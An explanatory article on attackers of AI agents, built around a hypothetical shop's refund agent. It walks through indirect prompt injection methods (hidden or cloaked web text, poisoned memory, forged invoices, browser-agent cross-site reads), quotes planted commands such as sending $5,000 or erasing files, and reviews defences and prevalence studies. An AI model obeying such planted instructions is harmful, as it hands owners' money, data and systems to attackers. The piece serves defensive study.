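# Threat actors who target AI agents: environment poisoners, insiders, configuration abusers and credential harvesters

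## AI agents as targets and the four kinds of attacker

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions such as sending email or running code. Businesses and individuals give agents access to mailboxes, databases, source code and payment systems, and often let them work for long stretches without supervision. An attacker who can steer an agent can use that access, and may never need to break into a computer because the agent already has the logins.

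Attackers fall into four kinds according to the access they start with. Environment poisoners can write something that the agent will read, insiders already have authority over the agent, configuration abusers can get to its settings, and credential harvesters have its passwords and keys.

Two related problems are separate from attacks on AI agents. In the first, criminals use their own agents to attack other people, so the agent does what its operator wants and the victim is someone else. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) draws on a year of investigating such operations. In the second, an agent does damage without being attacked, for instance by deleting the wrong files after misreading a request. Some classifications are broader. *A double-edged bleeding edge*, from the security company Sophos, covers both attacks that use AI and attacks that target it. That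 scope makes sense for a firm that tracks criminals, but it is less useful to someone defending an agent, because limits on what a shop's agent may do will not stop a criminal whose own agent writes convincing fraudulent emails.

### The agent loop

A hypothetical kitchen equipment shop has an AI support agent that can read the support mailbox, query the customer database and send refunds. Its standing instructions are to refund purchases of up to $200 when the database shows that the item has been returned, and to pass anything larger to a member of staff.

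A customer writes that a $180 coffee grinder arrived broken and that she has posted it back. Ordinary software around the model combines the standing instructions, a description of each tool and the customer's email into one long text. This is the context, which is all the text the model has when it decides what to do next. The model outputs a request to look up the order. The software runs the query and adds the result to the context, which now shows that the $180 grinder was returned on Tuesday. The model then uses the longer context to output a request for a $180 refund. The software sends this request to the payment company and adds the confirmation to the context, and the model writes a reply to the customer. The cycle starts again with the next email.

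*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, describes the same cycle in general terms. An agent uses retrieval tools to bring in information and execution tools to change something outside itself. A planner breaks the task into steps and an actor carries them out, though in a simple agent like the shop's, one model does both jobs. Many agents also have a memory that holds notes on earlier work, which the software fetches and puts back into the context.

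Everything a tool returns is added to the same text as the shop's own instructions and stays there while the model chooses its next step. The model only produces text, while other software holds the payment key and makes the payments. An attacker can therefore manipulate the text, or bypass the model and target the settings and the key.

### Why the model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

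*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares the two attacks. SQL is a language for commanding databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of database code into a field such as the name box on a web form, and a badly written website passes it to the database as part of a command. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which sends the command and the user's entry separately, so that the database never executes the entry, whatever it contains.

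A language model has no such separate channel. It receives a single sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and predicts the next one. The shop's instructions and the customer's email come from different people but reach the model in the same sequence. David C writes that current models "simply do not enforce a security boundary between instructions and data". For example, a job applicant might hide a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the candidate, and the model may follow it even though the recruiter supplied the CV only for assessment. This is usually called indirect prompt injection, which means placing instructions in content that an agent will read so that it follows them as if they came from its owner.

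Developers have tried training models to prioritise the owner's instructions, labelling outside content as data, and running detectors for injected orders. David C grants that such techniques can make an attack harder, but they all try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none. Blocking known phrases is a particularly poor defence, because an attacker can reword an order endlessly. David C would rather treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with broad rights that is tricked into using them for someone with fewer rights. Engineers can fix the classical kind, but David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully fix this one.

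That claim is about models, so it doesn't rule out protections built around them. CaMeL, a design for protecting agents, works out the steps of a task from the owner's request alone. Outside text can supply values for those steps but cannot add or redirect one. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated email, banking and travel jobs, against 84% without the protection, which is a modest loss. The shop would benefit less than one might expect from these figures, because the customer's email is supposed to influence whether a refund happens. A false claim in the right format would still go through as data.

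Memory can make the confusion last. MITRE (2026), an American non-profit research organisation, investigated OpenClaw, an open-source agent that carries out tasks on its users' own systems. It found that OpenClaw stored web pages, user commands and add-on output in the same way, without a trust level or an expiry date. So an instruction planted on a web page in March could re-enter the agent's context in June, looking like any other note.

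### Why harm scales with permissions

To judge how bad a successful injection would be, David C recommends assuming that the attacker can do whatever they could have done with direct access to the agent's tools. For the shop, that means refunds of up to $200 each. There is no limit on the total, so fifty successful emails could cost the shop $10,000.

The database tool may be the greater danger. If it can look up any customer, a planted instruction can have the agent fetch a stranger's address and put it in a reply, both of which are routine actions for the agent. Tallam calls this tool chain abuse, in which a series of individually permitted actions adds up to something forbidden. A system that checks one action at a time will miss it. Tallam also describes connections that open a whole mailbox when the task concerns one conversation. An attacker who steers the agent then gets access to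 the other conversations too.

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, describes agents as commonly having more permissions than standard user accounts. In OpenClaw, an extreme case, a single agent took in untrusted content, had full control of the file system, could reach stored credentials and the network, and could delete files or send data out without approval.

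Kim and colleagues rate agents on seven dimensions: the outside data they rely on, the sensitivity of what they can reach, who sets their sequence of steps, the actions open to them, their tools, their memory and their user interface. More freedom on any of these makes an agent more useful but also gives attackers more opportunities. The shop's agent is exposed on outside data, because anyone can email it, and on actions, because it can move money. Its tools are less of a risk because the list is short and fixed.

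David C endorses a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some person, its privileges should drop to that person's. In Tallam's formal version, authority passes along a chain from a person to an agent, and perhaps on to another agent, and the last agent may do only what every link is permitted to do. If an employee may refund up to $500 and the agent up to $200, the agent may refund up to $200 when acting for that employee. A customer has no right to issue refunds, so an agent acting on a customer's email would have none either.

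Applying the rule strictly would end automatic refunds, which were the reason for having the agent, so few shops will accept it. A shop can instead make the refund depend on a record the customer cannot write to, such as the warehouse's log of returned parcels, and have ordinary code check it. David C puts most weight on safeguards like this, which constrain what the system can do without relying on the model's judgement.

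### The four kinds, by starting access

An environment poisoner can write to something the agent reads but has no access to the agent itself. An insider misuses legitimate access to the agent or to the organisation's systems. A configuration abuser alters an agent's settings or add-ons, or exploits settings that the owner left unsafe. The settings, or configuration, define the agent's standing instructions, tools, permissions and connections. An add-on is a third-party component that gives the agent new tools or instructions. A credential harvester steals logins, keys or tokens that give access to an agent's account or that the agent holds.

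| Kind | Access needed | Usual method | Usual motive | Trace left behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment poisoner | Can write to an email, web page, document or other source that the agent reads | Plants orders or false information and waits | Money, mischief, commercial advantage | The planted text, if the owner logs what the agent read; failed tool calls from earlier attempts |
| Insider | Legitimate authority over the agent or inside the organisation | Gives ordinary-looking orders, or falsifies records that the agent relies on | Money, grievance | Actions under a valid login, hard to tell from normal work |
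| Configuration abuser | A way to the agent's settings or add-ons | Changes instructions, limits or tools; supplies a malicious add-on; uses an unprotected control panel | Money, espionage | A changed setting or a new add-on, then actions that fit the new rules |
| Credential harvester | Possession of a password, key, token or session cookie | Logs in as the agent or its user, or goes straight to the connected service | Money, espionage | Logins from unfamiliar places; transactions with no match in the agent's log |

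These motives are only tendencies. Money is the easiest motive to document. MITRE's catalogue describes thieves who take over customers' accounts with AI providers and resell the access. A manufacturer might plant text on its own pages to make shopping agents favour its products and so increase sales. A spy gains more from a login that keeps working for months. But the type of access doesn't establish the motive, since a dismissed employee with a grudge could use any of the four routes.

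Access is a better basis than motive for sorting attackers because the shop can close a control panel or cancel a key, but it cannot change why people want its money. Kim and colleagues instead sort attackers into external, user-level and internal adversaries, and Tallam's list includes compromised tools and malicious agents.

Many attacks involve more than one kind of access, and the label depends on where the attack starts. MITRE reports that in January 2026 a security researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet and read the passwords for connected services from the configuration file. This counts as configuration abuse because it began with unsafe settings, even though it ended with access to credentials. In a February case, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer built a web page whose hidden instructions led the agent to run a script, which added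 orders to the standing instructions the agent would follow from then on. That is environment poisoning because the attack started with the web page, although the script also changed the agent's settings. An administrator who abuses their own right to edit the settings is an insider, and a stranger who does so with the administrator's stolen password is a credential harvester.

### One fraudulent refund, four routes

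Suppose the attacker or a friend has bought the $180 coffee grinder from the shop. In each case, the attacker wants to keep the grinder and get the $180 back.

The environment poisoner sends an email containing a passage that imitates an internal note from the shop's returns desk, saying that the database is out of date and the refund should go ahead. If the model treats that passage as coming from the shop, it requests the payment. A buyer who merely lies about having posted the parcel also puts text where the agent will read it, but Kim and colleagues class the lie as malicious data and the imitation note as indirect prompt injection. The agent can catch the lie by following the shop's rule about checking the database, whereas the note is meant to make the agent ignore that rule. The email stays in the mailbox afterwards, and anyone who reads it with some suspicion will see what happened.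 David C adds that attackers will probably have to refine an attack before it works, so a run of failed tool calls may be an early warning.

The insider works in customer support and has a valid login. They tell the agent that the parcel came back this morning and ask it to refund the order, or they mark the grinder as returned in the database and let the agent find the entry. The agent behaves as the shop intended. Whether the shop can trace the payment to the employee depends on its records. If the agent makes all payments through its own account, the payment company's log lists only the agent. Tallam calls this audit opacity, meaning that the owner cannot later reconstruct what the agent did or under whose authority.

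The configuration abuser finds the agent's control panel on the open internet with no password and deletes the instruction that refunds require a return. They then email the shop to ask for a refund. The email contains nothing suspicious, and the model approves the refund because its altered instructions allow it. Someone reviewing that day's correspondence would see a correctly handled request. The evidence of tampering is in the settings' change history, if the shop keeps one.

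The credential harvester wants the key that the shop's software uses with the payment company. Such keys are often kept in configuration files, which MITRE attributes to convenience, since safer stores exist. Malware on an employee's laptop copies the file, and the thief sends a refund request straight to the payment company without involving the agent. The payment company's log then contains a refund with no matching email, database query or model output in the agent's log, and a routine comparison of the two would expose it. If the thief instead steals an employee's session cookie (the small file that keeps a browser logged in), he can give the agent orders under the employee's name. In the log, this looks like the work of an insider, and the shop may accuse the wrong person.

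Now suppose the shop moves the returns rule from the standing instructions into the refund tool, which then pays only if the warehouse has scanned the parcel. This change is well worth making, but it stops only one of the four attackers. The poisoner's email fails, however persuasive, unless the poisoner can also write to the warehouse record. An insider who can enter a false scan still gets the money, as does a configuration abuser who can switch the check off. A thief with the payment key can take money without running the refund tool.

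### Grading the evidence

An invented refund is not evidence of what criminals do, and the literature on agents is often unclear about which attacks were real crimes and which were demonstrations. For example, Kim and colleagues open their survey with recent incidents, including the use of prompt injection to reach private repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. They do not make clear whether a thief did this or a researcher showing that it was possible, a difference that matters a great deal to a defender with a limited budget.

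MITRE's older catalogue, ATT&CK, avoids the difficulty by excluding one side of it. MITRE adds a technique to ATT&CK only when someone has observed real attackers using it, and turns away anything hypothetical or seen only in a laboratory. ATLAS, the catalogue for AI systems, accepts laboratory results too, so a reader needs some way to tell the entries apart. MITRE's *Updates* (2025), the release notes for that September, introduced three grades of evidence:

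- **Feasible**: the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated**: it has worked in a demonstration on a realistic AI system, or in a red team exercise, where people attack a system in order to test it.
- **Realized**: a threat actor has used it in a real incident.

Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that MITRE has since added a filter by grade to the catalogue's website and moved to monthly releases. In the July 2026 release, the techniques most relevant to agents stood as follows.

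| Technique | Attacker who depends on it | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | Environment poisoner | Demonstrated |
| Poisoning data that an agent's tool retrieves | Environment poisoner | Feasible |
| Direct prompt injection, by a user of the model | Anyone who can give the agent orders, insiders included | Realized |
| Changing an agent's configuration | Configuration abuser | Demonstrated |
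| Hidden instructions in a tool's description | Configuration abuser | Demonstrated |
| Hidden code in a tool | Configuration abuser | Realized |
| Taking credentials from an agent's configuration | Credential harvester | Demonstrated |
| Using stolen application access tokens | Credential harvester | Demonstrated |
| Sending data out through an agent's tools | Any of the four | Realized |

Prompt injection as a whole is graded Realized because of its direct form. The indirect form, which environment poisoners depend on, is graded one step lower, so the parent entry alone would mislead a reader about it. A grade also applies to a technique in general, not to every product. MITRE's OpenClaw report marks malicious add-ons as Realized, although researchers carried out all four of its OpenClaw cases and the real incidents happened elsewhere. A Realized grade means that an attacker has used the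 technique, but showing that anyone lost money or data takes separate evidence.

Grades also change, mostly upwards. In February 2026 MITRE graded the destruction of data through an agent's tools as Demonstrated, and by July it had raised the grade to Realized. The catalogue can also lag behind events. Sophos (2026) describes an incident involving Salesloft's Drift chatbot, in which OAuth tokens, which let one service act in a user's account on another without the password, led directly to the compromise of customers' Salesforce systems. That looks very much like a real use of stolen application access tokens, a technique that ATLAS still graded as Demonstrated in July 2026. A low grade is therefore better read as the minimum that the evidence supports, because criminals may already be using the technique.

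## How environment poisoners plant instructions for an agent

An environment poisoner has to plant instructions in content that the agent collects for itself. The attacker chooses something the agent will read, gets the agent to reach it, and hides or disguises an instruction there. If the model follows the instruction, the agent acts and the attacker collects the result. The attacker can't see most of this process. Someone who emails the kitchen shop's support agent doesn't know which model will read the message or what else will be in its context, and may never learn why an attempt failed.

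### The steps of an attack

Attackers choose where to plant instructions based on the agent's job. Browsing agents read web pages, and office assistants read email, calendar invitations and shared documents. Coding agents read the files in a repository (a project's store of code), its documentation and bug reports filed by strangers. Attackers can also use any other tool result if an outsider can write to the record behind it. At the shop, an attacker could type an instruction into the delivery-notes box of an order form. When the agent looked up the order weeks later, the instruction would come from the shop's own database, which would make it look more trustworthy than an email from a stranger.

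The attacker then has to expose the agent to the content. Email makes this easy, because anyone who knows the address can send a message. An attacker who uses a web page has to wait for agents to visit, but Zychlinski (2025) points out in *A Whole New World* that this takes little effort, because one malicious site can catch any agent that visits. Kim and colleagues describe another method, which targets coding agents. Models sometimes invent the names of software packages, so attackers register malicious packages under the names that models often invent. An agent that makes this mistake then looks for the attacker's package itself.

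The instruction also has to suit the agent's tools, since an agent that can only summarise pages cannot follow an order to send money. In Zychlinski's example, a user asks an agent to summarise the products on a website. The site contains hidden instructions to send the browser's history and cookies to the attacker's server and then continue with the summary. Because the user receives a good summary, they have no reason to investigate.

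An attacker can also extract data by getting the agent to put a web address in its reply, with private information written into the address. If the surrounding software fetches that address automatically, the request delivers the information to the attacker's server. Kim and colleagues cite a demonstration called EchoLeak, in which a malicious document in a business email led an agent to leak sensitive data without any action by the user. Some poisoners don't need any data sent back, such as a seller who only wants the agent to write a glowing review.

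### Hiding the instruction

*Fooling AI Agents*, published by Unit 42 in March 2026, catalogues instructions that researchers found on live websites. Unit 42 is the threat research team of Palo Alto Networks, which sells products to detect such pages. The most elaborate example was a page advertising "military glasses", with a fake discount and fabricated customer comments. The page's code contained 24 attempts to make an AI advertising reviewer approve the scam, which the attackers had labelled by technique. Adding more attempts takes little effort, and only one has to get past the filters. Unit 42 thinks this was the first reported case of its type, but knows of no working ad-checking system that such an attack has fooled.

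Many of the hiding places rely on a difference between what a person sees and what the model receives. A person sees the page as the browser draws it, while an agent may read the underlying code or all the text in it. Attackers can therefore hide text from people but keep it readable to the model by shrinking it to zero size, making it transparent, matching it to the background color or placing it thousands of pixels off the screen.

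Another family of techniques uses the page's markup, the code that gives a page its structure. The attacker stores the instruction as the value of an attribute, a label attached to a page element, or in a section of an image file that ordinary software treats as inert data. A model given the raw code reads the instruction, even though conventional programs skip over it.

Attackers can also use a script that decodes the instruction and inserts it into the page in the visitor's browser, so a scanner that inspects only the page as first delivered finds nothing suspicious. Some scripts wait before inserting the text, to evade scanners that stop monitoring the page after a fixed time. One variant draws the words as a picture, for agents that read the screen with text recognition.

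Plain visible text was the most common method in Unit 42's data, accounting for 37.8% of cases. It often sits in the page footer, where few people look. One personal site followed its copyright notice with a request for any agent working for a company to hand over contact details. A defence that only removes text humans can't see would miss this. In a related method, the attacker adds the instruction to the end of a link to a legitimate website, after the # sign, and so doesn't need to control the site.

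Attackers also disguise the wording of their instructions to get past filters that search for known phrases. They swap in identical-looking letters from other alphabets, insert invisible characters, split a sentence across several elements or repeat the instruction in other languages. But most of the instructions Unit 42 found relied on ordinary social engineering, such as posing as an administrator or describing the instruction as a compliance check. These proportions are uncertain, because a detector can miss disguises it doesn't know how to recognise.

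### Pages shown only to agents

Anyone who opens a page's code can find text hidden in it. A website can avoid leaving this evidence by sending agents a different page from the one people see. Fraudsters have long used a similar technique, called cloaking, to show harmless pages to search engines and security companies while showing victims the scam. Zychlinski, who works at the software company JFrog, argues that agents are easy to single out. The automation software behind many of them leaves a recognisable marker in the browser, some developers publish their agents' identifying details, and agents hosted in the cloud connect from data centres. Agents can also be recognised when they fill in a form instantly.

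To test this, Zychlinski built an internal website that showed people an ordinary page of documentation for programmers. When the server recognised an agent, it sent a page that required authentication before showing the documentation. The agent had to supply a secret key stored on the user's computer, and the page gave the command for retrieving it. Zychlinski ran the test in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, using Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the attack succeeded in all cases.

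That result covers one website, one lure and one agent product. Zychlinski doesn't report the number of trials, and all three models date from 2025. The result shows that the method can work, but it is little evidence of how often it would. The page needed no invisible text because a request to authenticate is roughly what a programmer would expect from a documentation site. Because of the cloaking, an owner who visits the address after an incident will probably see the harmless page, so the only reliable evidence is a log of exactly what the agent received.

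Zychlinski suggests that developers vary their agents' technical details so that the agents blend in with human visitors. This would help, but honest website owners also use those details to recognise and manage automated traffic. Security companies could send out crawlers disguised as agents, in the hope that a malicious site shows them the page it reserves for agents.

### What one page can reach through a browser agent

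Since 1995, browsers have used the same-origin policy to stop one site from reading another's data, so a shopping page can't read the email open in the next tab. An agent built into the browser can read both, because the user may want it to. Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) describes a University of Washington study of seven browsers with built-in agents. In four of them, an injection on one page could get the agent to read other sites' data, even though the same-origin policy itself still worked.

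The researchers ran those tests in late January and early February 2026, and some of the products may have changed before *Yet another research breaks the hype bubble for AI browsers* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reported them in July. Later demonstrations went further. In March, Zenity (2026), an Israeli cybersecurity company, disclosed attacks on Perplexity's Comet browser that reached local files and stole credentials. By August it had extended them to Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, ChatGPT Atlas and Microsoft's Edge, according to CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers*. Ordinary emails, calendar invitations and web pages triggered the attacks, and in the worst cases Zenity ran its own code on the user's machine.

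Zenity showed what an attacker could do with these products, but nobody has established that criminals have done it. PointGuard AI's *PleaseFix Hijacks Agentic Browsers Without User Approval* notes that the research did not confirm widespread exploitation.

### False data with no instruction in it

A poisoner can mislead an agent with malicious data that contains no instructions, as a buyer does by lying about a returned parcel. Kim and colleagues' examples include harmful software packages and false values in financial transactions. Suppose the kitchen shop has a second agent that pays suppliers, and an attacker alters an invoice to show their own bank account number and puts it in a shared folder. The shop has told the agent to pay the account on the invoice, so the agent pays the attacker.

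A detector that looks for planted instructions will miss a false account number on an invoice, because there is no instruction to find. Training a model to obey only its owner doesn't help either, since the model is following its owner's instructions when it pays the invoice. People who pay invoices by hand fall for the same trick. The remedy for both is to compare the account number with a record that the sender cannot edit.

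### Poisoned memory

False data does more damage when the agent saves it to memory. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, built an attack called GhostWriter that exploits this. In their example, an attacker emails the user to say that a colleague has a new address, and the agent saves it. Days later, the user asks the agent to email the colleague, and the message goes to the attacker. The user's request was harmless, and the attacker's original email may no longer be in the agent's context.

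The planted memory only works if the agent retrieves it at the right moment. Many agents use software that converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with related meanings get similar numbers. The software then retrieves the memories closest to the user's request. The GhostWriter attacker can exploit this without access to the victim's agent. The attacker sorts a public archive of emails from the energy company Enron into topics, picks the topic nearest to the request the victim is likely to make, and rewords the planted message until its average similarity to that topic passes a threshold.

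Torres and colleagues tested GhostWriter on five memory systems with four models. The agents stored the planted content in about 98% of trials, and planted memories changed what the agents did about 60% of the time on average. The team had adapted research systems to a simulated mailbox and calendar, so the results are better evidence about common memory designs than about any finished product.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) describes several other ways to plant content in an agent's memory. An attacker can write an instruction to remember something, or make the instruction conditional on a reply the user is likely to give anyway, such as "yes". An attacker can also exploit compaction, in which an agent condenses a long history into a shorter one, by repeating a claim in several places so that the agent treats it as important and keeps it. Finally, an attacker can plant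 a false account of how someone did a task before, which the agent copies as a precedent.

*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, July 2026) reports a harder test, using agent software that people actually run. The attacker sends one email and gets no feedback. The attack succeeds only if the email plants a false memory, the agent's reply doesn't reveal it, and the memory affects what the agent does in a later session. The researchers trained a model to write such emails by practising on a local imitation of a personal agent, rewarding it when the agent stored the memory and when the agent's reply didn't mention it. On 56 test cases, the attack met all three conditions 87.5% of the time against OpenClaw running GPT-5.4, and 71.4% against Claude Sonnet 4.6.

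Those rates are for background work, when the agent checks the mailbox on a schedule with no user waiting for an answer. The rates fell to 75.0% and 48.2% when a user had asked for the check. Five simpler attacks, mostly variations on a plain order to save something silently, never succeeded against either model. An amateur who copies an old trick from the internet will therefore probably fail, but someone with the skill to train an attack model has a good chance of succeeding.

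### Who plants instructions, and why

Unit 42 grades planted instructions by what the attacker seems to want, because it can seldom see whether an instruction worked.

| Severity | Apparent aim | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Nuisance, or protection of the site's content, with no lasting harm | Getting a recipe in place of an answer; stopping bots from reading a page |
| Medium | Steering a judgement that doesn't involve money | Passing off a job applicant as highly qualified; suppressing bad reviews |
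| High | Direct financial gain, or getting a scam past a check | Unauthorised payments; approval of a fraudulent advertisement |
| Critical | Damage to systems or exposure of confidential information | Deleting a database; leaking a company's contact list |

Scammers want payments or automated approval of their pages. Besides the advertisement for glasses, Unit 42 found hidden text that directed agents to send $5,000 to a PayPal account. Another page offered running shoes at half price, with an off-screen message that presented the purchase as an urgent system test. The payment scams work only if they reach an agent that can pay without asking anyone, which limits their chances, but the scammer loses nothing when they fail.

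Some businesses and scammers plant instructions to make agents recommend their sites. On the website of a spa in Costa Rica, hidden text told agents to write only praise and to make up comparisons that favoured the business. An imitation of a betting site used a visible footer to present itself as the only trusted official source. Although the two requests are similar, Unit 42 rates the spa's as medium severity and the betting site's as high because the betting site would lead people to a phishing page. Customers would find either request hard to notice, because they see a confident answer from the assistant and can't tell who influenced it.

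Some job applicants plant instructions simply to appear more qualified. One personal website carried invisible text telling AI systems to label its owner extremely qualified, while turning other agents away. This is dishonest, but it mainly harms the employer and the other candidates, and anyone who reads the applicant's history carefully can correct the assessment.

Other site owners mainly want automated visitors to leave. They may plant nonsense, or phrases meant to trigger an assistant's safety filters so that it refuses to process the page. One owner combined a demand to stop scraping with commands that would erase the visiting computer's files and overload it. Unit 42 rates that page critical. An agent able to run commands would erase its computer's files, even though the owner may have meant only to scare off bots.

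Pranksters are difficult to tell apart from these owners. A blogger writing about accessibility settings hid a request to print the word "cabbage" five million times, which could be a joke, a protest against scraping or both. Defenders rarely need to know the motive, because an agent that follows a harmless joke request on a web page may well follow a request for customer records in the same place.

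### What each defence prevents

Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, calls indirect prompt injection "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on". Google collects new attacks, generates variations on them and retrains its defences with the results. It also keeps fixed rules for things such as links and sequences of tool use. Staff can change these rules quickly while the slower retraining goes on.

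Training a model to follow only its owner's instructions works best against crude orders and less well against planted text that passes for useful information. This training is probably part of why the simple memory attacks failed. But Zhang and colleagues found that Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions in outside content, still stored the false memory in 49% of cases. Training also offers little protection against false data, because such data contains no instruction for the model to refuse.

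Developers can also mark untrusted text, a technique known as spotlighting. The marks help a model recognize where a web page begins, but the model can still disregard them. They also don't help when the owner wants the agent to act on the marked text, as with the shop's refunds.

Filters are meant to remove planted instructions before the model reads them. They catch familiar wording, but Kim and colleagues report that attackers who adapt to a particular filter often get past it, and a stricter filter also blocks more legitimate messages. The filter DataSentinel missed about 92% of the emails in Zhang and colleagues' tests. An auditing tool that checks the agent's whole record of actions afterwards missed 93% of attacks on OpenClaw, but only 40% on the Claude Code SDK, Anthropic's kit for building agents.

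Permission limits work even if the attack goes unnoticed. If the shop's agent can't send email to new addresses, a planted instruction can't make it do so, however cleverly the attacker words it. The attacker can still misuse whatever the agent is allowed to do, such as writing replies to customers.

Many products therefore ask the user to approve risky actions. Kim and colleagues warn that frequent requests wear people down until they approve without reading, and that many users can't judge the risk anyway. In Zenity's browser attacks, approval prompts did not reliably stop every attack chain. The user may also have switched the prompts off. The Hacker News (2026) describes a July flaw in Claude for Chrome that let another browser extension forge a task. By default the user still had to click an approval box, but in "Act without asking" mode the task ran with no prompt. Although the forged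 task came from a hostile extension rather than planted content, the approval box is the same safeguard in both cases.

Designs such as CaMeL give the strongest protection. They keep outside text away from decisions by having a separate model with few privileges read the untrusted content. Developers can also divide an agent by task, so that the part reading a shopping site has no access to email, which would block the cross-site reading in the University of Washington study. These designs suit jobs whose steps are clear in advance, but they work poorly when the agent has to read something before it can choose its next step, and they still let false data through.

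Memory needs a check of its own, at the point where the agent saves something. Torres and colleagues propose AM-Sentry, which comes in three levels of strictness. At the middle level, a model scores each candidate memory from 0 to 1 on how identifiable its origin is, how far to trust it, what type it is and how useful it will be. Ordinary code then calculates:

- usefulness = 0.6 × utility + 0.4 × trust
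- vulnerability = type × (1 − origin)

The agent saves the memory only if usefulness is above 0.4 and vulnerability is below 0.6. An instruction (type score 1.0) from an untrusted email (origin score 0.2) has a vulnerability of 0.8, so the code rejects it. Contact details have a type score of only 0.1, so a false change of address from the same sender has a vulnerability of just 0.08. If the model rates it essential, its usefulness is 0.6 even with no trust, and the formula would admit the attack that Torres and colleagues use as their illustration. Their strictest level also checks whether a memory could redirect messages or contradicts something already stored, which should catch more of these attacks. They report that AM-Sentry greatly reduces successful attacks while keeping the agent useful.

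A simpler defense is for users to ask the agent what it did. When Zhang and colleagues asked for a full account of the agent's actions, the share of attacks on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 that succeeded completely and went unnoticed fell from 75% to under 2%. The agent still saved the false memory in 68% of cases, so the user has to read the account and delete the entry, and no user is there to do so when the agent checks the mailbox overnight.

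## How common planted instructions are and how often they work

Planted instructions are rare on the public web, and most that researchers have found are pranks or attempts to keep bots away. A few are scams, but the researchers who found them have not confirmed any victims. In tests, success rates range from near zero to 100%, depending mainly on the agent and on how much effort the attacker makes.

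### Counting instructions on the web

The best available count comes from Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang's *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026). They searched 1.2 billion addresses in the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

The search used 3,963 phrases typical of planted instructions, many of them variations on a command for a model to ignore its earlier instructions. The phrases turned up 27,860 times, but more than half of the matches were false alarms, such as tutorials and news articles that quote an instruction to explain it. Two reviewers identified the real planted instructions by checking where each phrase appeared on the page and whether it was an order to a machine.

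The count is a minimum. A phrase search misses unusual wording, most languages other than English and text inside images. The archive's crawler also misses pages that a site shows only to agents and most pages behind a login. The archive doesn't include email, calendar invitations or shared documents, so the count doesn't measure how many planted instructions reach an office assistant's mailbox.

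Far fewer people than pages are involved, since all 9,676 pages belong to 285 hosts (roughly, websites) out of 24.8 million. Site operators planted 80.6% of the instructions on their own sites, often in HTTP headers, the technical information that a server sends ahead of a page. Another 17.6% came from people who supply content such as job adverts to a platform, and only 1.8% came from comments and forum posts. One site carried 1,262 instructions, across 359 pages, for agents to send their users to its address.

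Many of the instructions are also old. Khodayari and colleagues checked copies of the same pages from a year earlier and found that about 66% already contained a planted instruction.

*AI threats in the wild* (April 2026) describes a similar search that Google ran on several editions of the archive. Software picked out pages with familiar phrases, the Gemini model classified each passage as relevant to the page's subject or out of place, and people reviewed the results. Google found that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

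Google doesn't say how many cases its 32% rise is based on, and a rise from 100 to 132 would matter much less than one from 10,000 to 13,200. Khodayari and colleagues found about 170 instructions that tried to steal data or run harmful commands. If Google started from a similar number, a 32% rise would mean about 54 more, but this is only a guess at the scale because the two teams defined their categories differently. The archive's monthly editions also vary between 2 and 3 billion pages, and Google doesn't say whether it corrected for this.

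The search left out most social media, because Common Crawl skips sites that require a login or forbid crawling. Google plans a separate study of those sites. Most of the planted instructions it found were crude. One apparent attempt at data theft was a website author's experiment, and Google saw no significant use of the theft techniques that security researchers had published in 2025. It still expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because agents are becoming more valuable targets and attackers can automate more of the work.

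### What the instructions ask for

Khodayari and colleagues also sorted the instructions by apparent aim. For this they added 3,312 instructions from Censys and Shodan, two services that catalogue internet-connected computers, bringing the total to 15,387. Instructions with more than one aim appear in more than one row.

| Apparent aim | Instructions | Typical request |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system | 8,894 | Output random numbers or endless nonsense |
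| Protecting the site's content | 4,093 | Don't train on this text or reuse personal details |
| Detecting AI visitors | 3,096 | Include a certain word in the reply |
| Unclear | 2,632 | Drop the current task and do something else |
| Improving a reputation or ranking | 1,521 | Write only a positive review |
| Stealing data | 13 | Reveal the agent's standing instructions or its secrets |

Thirteen instructions, fewer than one in a thousand, were attempts to steal data. Most were requests for the agent's standing instructions, and only four were for other secrets. Wording varied little, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of the collection. The most common template, a request for random numbers, appeared 3,504 times on 373 hosts.

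In Unit 42's data, 28.6% of planted instructions sought irrelevant output, 14.2% tried to destroy data and 9.5% tried to get past AI content moderation. Destructive commands make up only about 1% of the collection by Khodayari and colleagues. Unit 42's share is most likely higher because it relied on its own telemetry, the records that a security company collects in its work, where suspicious pages are probably overrepresented. It also gives no total number of cases, so 14.2% could be a handful of pages or several hundred.

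The two studies also differ on how many planted instructions are visible. In Unit 42's data, plain visible text is the most common delivery method, followed by instructions stored in the attributes of page elements (19.8% in the article's text, 18.6% in its chart) and text hidden by the page's styling rules (16.9%). Khodayari and colleagues instead class about 87% of instructions as invisible to visitors. Part of the gap comes from HTTP headers, which browsers never display and which account for half of their collection. They also count text outside the visible part of the screen as hidden, and that may include the footers that Unit 42 treats as visible.

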